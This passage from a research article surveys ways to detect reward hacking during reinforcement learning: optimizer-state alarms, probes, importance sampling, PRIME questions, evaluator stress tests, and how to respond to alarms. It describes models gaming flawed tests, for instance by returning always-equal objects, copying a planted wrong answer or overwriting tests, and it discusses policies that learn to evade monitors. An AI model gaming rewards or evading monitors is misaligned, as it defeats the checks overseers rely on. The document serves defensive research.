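Suppose two clean runs have typical $\sqrt{v}$ values of 1 and 3, and two hacking runs have values of 2 and 4, all in units of $10^{-7}$. The values stay constant within each run and differ only because of the seeds. The detector gives each test checkpoint the label of the most similar training checkpoint. If checkpoints from every run appear in both sets, it is right every time. If it has to judge a whole run it has never seen, it is wrong every time, because the most similar value always belongs to a run of the other kind. (That is the worst arrangement. With many runs and random labels, it would be right about half the time.)

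In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) give a similar example about diagnosing Parkinson's disease from walking speed, and measure the effect on real data. Their software identified people's activities from phone sensors. With data from two people, its error was 2% when each person's records appeared in both the training and test sets, and 27% when it was tested on someone new. With data from 30 people, the error on new people fell to about 7%, still more than three times the misleading 2%.

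Optimizer state makes the problem worse because, at a decay rate of 0.999, $v$ changes so slowly that it is almost identical in neighbouring checkpoints. *Tri-Info* (2026), which predicts failures in robot-control models, avoids the problem by assigning whole trajectories to training or test before cutting them into shorter pieces. It also sets its alarm threshold using only successful examples from the training set.

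Separate runs can share information too. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicted how long lines of software would survive and scored the predictions by concordance, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was 0.83 when the data was split by file, about 0.75 when lines added together were kept on the same side of the split, and 0.72 when the predictions were made forward in time. Reinforcement-learning runs that start from the same checkpoint are related in the same way as lines added together. The 33 main runs in which Lyu and colleagues had planted tricks came from just three starting policies, so a detector trained on some of those runs and tested on others could learn features of the starting policies. All runs from one starting policy therefore belong on the same side of the split.

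### How many alarms would be real

A monitor can do well on these measures and still produce mostly false alarms, because shifts may be rare. Suppose 1 run in 20 shifts, and the monitor catches 80% of shifts and flags 10% of normal runs. In 1,000 runs:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Objective shifts | 50 | 40 |
| Normal | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct. For 80% to be correct, the monitor could raise only 10 false alarms alongside those 40. With 950 normal runs, that is a false-alarm rate of about 1.05%.

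This problem would not show up in the matched experiment. With four arms of equal size, a quarter of the runs contain a rewarded loophole. If all of those runs shift, 73% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The researchers should therefore use the rate of shifts expected in practice to calculate the share of alarms that would be correct.

The average false-alarm rate can also mislead. If the monitor flags 30% of the runs that learn a harmless skill and none in the other two normal arms, its average over the three arms is 10%. But most real training runs are supposed to teach skills. If the rate in practice is 30%, there would be 285 false alarms alongside the 40 real ones, and only 12% of all alarms would be real.

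These rates are for whole runs, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance were 0.1% at each of 300 steps and the steps were independent, 26% of normal runs would trigger at least one. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring readings are correlated, but a threshold that rarely gives a false alarm at any one step may still flag many normal runs.

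With 20 runs in each arm, having no false alarms in the 60 normal runs would only show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below about 5%. At 5%, fewer than half of the alarms would be real. Showing that the rate is as low as 1.05% would take about 285 normal runs without a false alarm. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs show that experiments of that size are possible with small models.

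### Changing the optimizer's state

An optimizer reading could warn of a shift without causing it. To test whether $m$ or $v$ helps cause the shift, researchers can copy a run shortly before the expected onset and continue the copies with different optimizer states. One copy keeps its state, another gets a fresh $m$, and a third gets a fresh $v$ or the $v$ from a matched run. If the shift begins at the same time in all of them, the optimizer state was probably not a cause.

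*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* shows why these tests need controls for step size. Small networks with two different training histories had equal measured performance but responded differently to further training. Resetting Adam removed about 95% of that difference over ten updates. When every network was made to move the same distance at each update, the difference was about 84% smaller than it had been originally. That restriction is a different learning rule, so this result doesn't show how much of the original difference came from larger steps. Li, Pandey and Chen found that a higher learning rate alone could increase hacking, so hacking experiments still need a control for step size.

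Swapping the first layer's values removed nearly all of the difference, even though that layer held only 5.9% of the total $v$. The output layers held 66%, and swapping theirs had almost no effect. A monitor that sums $v$ over the whole network could therefore miss the part that influences learning.

In another experiment, Qinyang Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, trained a model on number sequences written by a second model that favoured owls. Copying only $m$ from the trained model into a matched control did not change the control's outputs at first. During later training on other data, the control's weights gradually diverged from the values they would otherwise have taken. Copying only $v$ did not have this effect.

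The effect of the same stored difference in weights and optimizer state depended on the training that followed. It raised the preference for owls under one continuation, lowered it by the same amount under another, and left it almost unchanged under a third. Xu designed these three continuations to produce contrasting results, but effects of both signs also appeared with ordinary data. A monitor that reads $m$ at one moment therefore could not predict which way the behaviour will change.

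Because these effects are delayed, researchers have to keep watching after an intervention. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) points out that eight steps cover much of the memory of $m$ but little of the memory of $v$.

Resetting the optimizer can also change the result by itself. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested an edit that changes a language model's weights but not what the model computes. After further training, the edited model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 0.277 higher than the control's when both started with fresh optimizer states. The gap was 0.058 when both kept their states and the edited model's optimizer averages were adjusted to match its new weights. The fresh-state runs also began a new learning-rate schedule. In a hacking experiment, the normal arms should get the same resets and schedules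 as the loophole arm.

Changing a decay rate is a milder intervention, and there are two ways to do it. Training with a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 instead of 0.999 changes the updates and may change the policy. Computing a second $v$ at 0.95 alongside the run tests whether the alarm depends on how quickly $v$ discounts old gradients, and affects only the monitor's reading.

### Replaying gradients under other settings

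That second calculation is a simple kind of replay, which feeds a run's gradients through Adam again with different settings. Replay is an attractive control because it needs no new training run. It gives exact answers about the monitor, such as when an alarm would have sounded with a different decay rate. Using it to predict what the model would have done is much riskier, because the gradients come from the path the model actually took.

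*Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (Kyo, October 2026), a registered study, compared such predictions with real runs. Kyo trained a small language model with $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$ and followed the output weights for one rare token, which occurred four times in the training text. During the run, the code calculated how far those weights would have moved with larger values of $\epsilon$. Kyo then trained models with those values. Kyo had decided beforehand to count the replay as wrong if the predicted and actual movement differed by more than a factor of four.

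| Value of $\epsilon$ | Actual movement compared with prediction, three seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | About 3.2 to 3.7 times as large | Within the limit |
| $10^{-4}$ | 8.9 to 11.4 times as large | Wrong on every seed |

Two more seeds, registered later, gave the same pattern. The smaller change passed only because the limit was generous, since a prediction off by a factor of three is still poor. A second type of output layer, tested only at $10^{-4}$, gave predictions that were off by factors of 5.0 to 7.7.

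The replay also failed when Kyo left $\epsilon$ alone and lowered the learning rate for just those weights. On a logarithmic scale, the movement shrank by only 37% to 45% of the predicted amount. At 40%, a predicted hundredfold reduction would be only about sixfold. One likely reason is that weights that have moved less are still far from where training is pushing them, so they keep receiving large gradients, an effect the replay doesn't include. A copy of the weights that recalculated its own gradient as it moved came within about 1% of closing the gap. Kyo's rules allowed a conclusion about the cause for only one of the three seeds, because the copy slightly overshot on the other two.

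The study covers one set of weights in ordinary language-model training, and its changes to $\epsilon$ were very large. Smaller changes over a few steps might be easier to predict. But reinforcement learning adds another source of error because the policy produces its own training data. If researchers recalculated a hacking run's updates at a lower learning rate, they would still be using gradients from hacks that the slower policy might never have tried. Only a real run at the lower rate can show whether the policy would have found those hacks.

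## Comparing optimizer readings with other warnings and acting on an alarm

An optimizer alarm would have to compete with warnings that researchers have already tested on models that learn to hack. Those warnings rely on labelled attempts, the model's answers to questions, its activations or its scores, and none uses $m$ or $v$. Most of them need some prior knowledge of the hack.

### Forecasting hacks while they are rare

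SimHack gives its warning before the run starts. Deng and colleagues replace the network with the probabilities that each prompt will produce a correct answer, a hack, or anything else. At each simulated step, the program draws attempts from these probabilities, gives them GRPO-style advantages, and shifts the probabilities for every prompt, using effects learned from real runs. It smooths the shifts with a running average like Adam's first moment, but computed from labelled attempts instead of gradients.

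The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted when hacks would reach half of all attempts under eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. One recipe had an error of exactly zero, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and so counted as reaching it at the final step. Without that recipe, the average error was 12.9%.

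The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. Four prompt orders chosen with the simulator delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. But SimHack forecasts what a recipe tends to do and takes no readings from the run in progress. It also needs a label for every attempt in the reference runs, so it can't forecast a hack that the labels don't cover.

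EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate hack rates from the model itself, using importance sampling. The method starts the model's reasoning with text that leads towards a hack, then gives each resulting hack a weight:

$$\frac{\text{chance that the monitored model writes this opening}}{\text{chance that the source of openings writes it}}$$

If the source writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the monitored model would write it once in a million, each hack that follows counts as one ten-thousandth of a hack. The best openings came from a "donor", a copy of the model fine-tuned on hacks that included no reasoning. When the donor does reason, its text still resembles the original model's.

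The estimated hack rates were inaccurate early on. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 hacks per billion attempts, while direct sampling found about 290,000 per billion. One reason is that early hacks looked accidental. At step 15, the reasoning in 35 of 56 hacks contained no exploit-related words, so openings about exploits did not capture how most hacks happened.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. By step 14, ranking the cases by trend put all six in which hacking later exceeded 10% above all ten in which it didn't (AUROC 1.00). The average hack rate passed 10% between steps 44 and 76, so the forecast came at least 30 steps in advance. But eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had never trained on hacks, which makes them easy to tell from the positive cases. The training was also supervised fine-tuning on example hacks, so the model didn't have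 to discover any loopholes. EleutherAI calls the result promising but inconclusive.

### What the policy knows about its reward

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a warning in the policy's understanding of its reward, which they call PRIME. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to everything. They classified a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

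At each checkpoint, the model answered three questions about each hack in a fixed set: whether the hack solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what mechanism would make it pass. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4.

The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking, defined as 25% of attempts, began near step 164. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so it wasn't an alarm rule fixed in advance. The lead would also be shorter if onset were defined as hacking in 10% of attempts.

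The score added information beyond the current hack rate. Among checkpoints where hacks made up less than 5% of attempts, those with low scores averaged 5% hacks 20 steps later, and those with high scores averaged 37%. Reading the model's reasoning was less sensitive, since the reasoning lacked about a third of the exploit knowledge that the questions revealed.

However, the lead comes from averaged curves in which hacking took over, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Honest training might also raise the part of the score that rose first, at step 27, because a better programmer can more easily tell whether a solution works.

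A policy that now rarely hacks can also have a high score, because the score measures an ability to hack, which can outlast the behaviour. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to the true reward. Hacks fell from 40% of attempts to 6% within 20 steps, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps after the switch, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

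### Probes on activations and simple output checks

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, the values its layers compute as it processes text. Beigi and colleagues found directions in activation space for the three parts of the PRIME score, and these signals appeared four to seven training steps before the same parts showed up in the model's answers. But they computed the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken over. A live monitor could have used such directions earlier only if they came from a previous run and still worked in this one.

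The causal evidence is better for these directions than for $m$ or $v$. Removing the directions from the activations reduced the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without the flawed tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* uses classifiers to estimate hacking at each token in fine-tuned models. The signal often appears early in the model's reasoning. That could help stop a bad response before it is finished, but it doesn't show that the signal can give a warning during training before a model learns to hack, because these models had already learned to.

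Some hacks can be detected without a probe. In a small experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted the result of ignoring every minus sign. The prompt contained that wrong number, and within about five training steps the model stopped calculating and copied it. A probe on the model's activations identified hacks with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time. Before the model began to write, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to guessing.

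The experimenter then required at least four lines of working, hoping to produce a hack that was harder to spot. Instead, the model learned to solve the problems honestly, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The experiment used one small model with a single run per setting, but it shows why a probe's score should always appear next to the score of a simple output check.

### Testing whether a high score survives small changes

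If a robot earns a high reward only when the simulated friction has one exact value, it is probably exploiting the simulator. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into a monitor. For text, they make five versions of an answer with a different format but the same content, and five with changed content but the same format. They then compare how much the judge's score drops:

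$$G = \frac{\text{drop from format changes}}{\text{drop from format changes} + \text{drop from content changes}}$$

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A high $G$ suggests that the score depends on formatting. In the paper's example of an honest summary, the drops are 0.08 and 0.15, so $G$ is 0.35. In its example of a gamed summary, the drops are 0.31 and −0.12, so $G$ is 1.63, although the paper describes $G$ as lying between 0 and 1. A working monitor would need a rule for negative drops.

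Akter and colleagues combined this test with two other detectors and tried them on language models trained against a fixed judge. They report that 74.2% of flags were correct and that the system caught 78.6% of gamed answers. These overall figures are identical to those for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, while a plain average of the eight is 72.0% and 75.6%. In reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots, the figures were 78.4% and 81.7%.

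In runs with ten checkpoints, the median warning came three checkpoints before people began to prefer the model's answers less than half the time. That point marks a visible fall in quality, and the gaming itself may have started earlier. One of the alarms tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, which fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over training with GPT-4 as the judge. Updating that correlation requires new human ratings, although Akter and colleagues describe the system as needing none after calibration.

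The full system had an F1 score of 0.734, compared with 0.694 without the stress test and 0.651 for a probe. The stress test therefore helps, but much of the performance comes from tracking the correlation.

### What an optimizer reading would add

| Warning | Cost | Access needed | Labels needed | Evidence of lead time | Separates a proxy from a skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer readings | Almost none | Gradients, $m$ and $v$ | Labelled runs to set a threshold | None for goal changes | Not shown; impossible to guarantee |
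| PRIME questions | Three answers per solution, each scored by two models | Checkpoints that can answer questions | A set of known hacks | About 40 steps | Partly; detects the ability to hack |
| Evaluator stress tests | 2.1–4.2% overhead | Outputs and the judge | Human ratings | Median of 3 checkpoints | Yes, for features that someone thought to vary |
| Importance sampling | A donor model and extra attempts | Weights and token probabilities | Example hacks and a checker for them | At least 30 steps, in fine-tuning | Yes, for hacks the checker recognizes |
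| SimHack | About 133 GPU-hours, plus sampling the starting model | Logs of earlier runs | Every attempt in those runs | Forecast before training | Yes, for labelled hacks |
| Activation probes | Little once trained | Activations | Labelled examples | A few steps more than PRIME questions, in hindsight | Depends on the labels |
| Output checks | Almost none | Outputs | A known hack or the right answer | None; they detect hacks that have occurred | Yes, for known hacks |

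During a run, optimizer readings are the only warnings compared here that need neither extra attempts nor a description of the hack. GRIFT also needs no description, but it computes a separate gradient for each response. The most plausible use of optimizer readings is therefore to decide when to run a more demanding test.

An optimizer alarm is worth having only if it catches shifts sooner than tests run on a fixed schedule, or allows fewer of those tests. If a loophole-free test takes as much compute as one training step, running it every 20 steps adds 5% to training compute and detects most shifts within 20 steps of onset.

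Deng and colleagues' smaller model would be good for testing this. Each run took about 13 GPU-hours, so repeating 40 runs with $m$ and $v$ logged would take about 530 GPU-hours. Their method would label every attempt, and with their $\beta_2$ of 0.99, $v$ would respond within tens of updates.

Laboratories already monitor training runs in other ways. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement-learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring during training. Neither list includes gradients or optimizer state.

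### What to do after an alarm

Because goal changes may be rare, most alarms could be false even with a good monitor. The response to an alarm should therefore start with steps that use few resources and are easy to reverse.

1. **Pause the run and save a checkpoint.** Save the weights, $m$, $v$, the step counter, the random seeds and the latest batch of attempts. A pause is worthwhile because hacking can take over within 20 steps. Then check the log for harmless causes, such as a new learning rate or stale attempts.
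2. **Run tests without the loophole.** Use complete test suites, swapped hints, or levels where the two goals call for different actions. Test several earlier checkpoints too, to see when the behaviour changed. If 3% of attempts are hacks, 100 attempts will include at least one about 95% of the time. At 1%, it takes about 300.
3. **Read the highest-reward attempts.** When every accepted answer earns the same reward, sort by advantage instead, which under GRPO puts rare successes first. Also read a random sample, to catch hacks that are already common.
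4. **Fix the reward and rerun from the last clean checkpoint.** Restore that checkpoint's own optimizer state. If resources allow, run a second copy with the old reward. If only that copy turns to hacking, the loophole was probably necessary for the change.

Continuing from the hacked checkpoint with a better reward saves compute but risks a fast relapse. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the policy that had stopped hacking under the true reward relapsed more than seven times as fast as it had first learned to hack. Training should therefore restart from the last checkpoint before the PRIME score rose, if someone has measured it, and not just from one before hacks became common.

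Closing a single loophole may not be enough either. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three loopholes, hacking shifted to the remaining one, which accounted for 85–91% of hacks. The model became better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more. The rerun therefore needs the same tests as the original run, plus a search for loopholes similar to the fixed one.

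If the tests find nothing, the engineers should record a false alarm and resume training with the threshold unchanged.

### When to stop early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) worked out when to stop training on a flawed proxy reward. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. In the paper's setting, improving the proxy reward at first also improves the true reward, but past some point the true reward falls.

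The vector $\eta$ describes a policy by recording how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. A reward is also a vector, and a policy's expected return is the dot product of the two. The angle $\theta$ between the proxy reward and the true reward measures how wrong the proxy could be. If $\theta$ is below 90 degrees, moving $\eta$ in the direction of the proxy reward raises both returns. But $\eta$ can't move in that direction forever, since no action can happen more than 100% of the time. Training then has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true return.

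The rule is to stop before a step from $\eta_i$ to $\eta_{i+1}$ if

$$\frac{J_1(\eta_{i+1}) - J_1(\eta_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

where $J_1$ is the proxy return and $R_1$ is the part of the proxy reward that changes in behaviour can affect. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour. Suppose $R_1$ has length 1 and the true reward is at most 30 degrees away, so the limit is 0.5. If successive steps gain 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 per unit, training should stop before the third. That step is about 66 degrees from the proxy, so it could be 96 degrees from the true reward and make things worse.

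Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small environments where they could calculate everything. The true return eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also requires a correct upper limit on $\theta$.

An optimizer reading can't supply the missing quantities. Adam's update size measures how far the weights move, not how much behaviour changes, and nothing in $m$ or $v$ gives $\theta$, the angle to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\eta$ from sampled attempts and $\theta$ from expert judgement of the true reward. They warn that estimating $\eta$ this way may be resource-intensive and noisy.

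The theory supports stopping when avoiding a fall in the true reward matters more than the progress lost by stopping. If an alarm is right 30% of the time, ending the run is worthwhile only if continuing a bad run would do more than 2.3 times as much harm as ending a good one. A short pause loses much less progress, so it is easier to justify. If the loophole-free tests then confirm a shift, the case for ending the run no longer depends on the alarm.

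### Training that keeps the reading low

Once people know that a high reading triggers an alarm, they may change the training to keep the reading low. Tighter gradient clipping, larger batches or a lower learning rate could prevent the alarm even if the policy's goal still changed. After any such adjustment, engineers need to measure the monitor's normal range again.

Penalizing the reading directly has a more serious effect, because training then favours any behaviour that earns reward with a low reading, whether it is honest work or a hack with small gradients. Gradient regularization is a penalty of this kind, and it only delayed the collapse on leaked answers.

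Experiments with other monitors have had mixed results. In one set, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests, and penalized attempts that a probe flagged. Hacking almost disappeared, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. But in runs where hacking occurred anyway, with either the probe or a language-model judge as the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. There were too few runs to show that the models had learned to evade it. In Akter and colleagues' tests, attackers who knew how the detector worked cut the share of correct flags to 65.9%.

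Even a monitor that never affects the reward can lose value if engineers restart runs until it flags nothing. Suppose 30% of runs turn to hacking, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. About 9% of the unflagged runs will be hacking, all in ways the monitor misses. If a penalty has also taught policies to avoid the monitor, so that it catches only 20% of hacking runs, about 28% of the unflagged runs will be hacking. That is close to the 30% rate among all runs, so the absence of a flag will be almost no evidence against hacking. To detect this problem, engineers need at least one behavioural test that they never train against or use to choose between runs.
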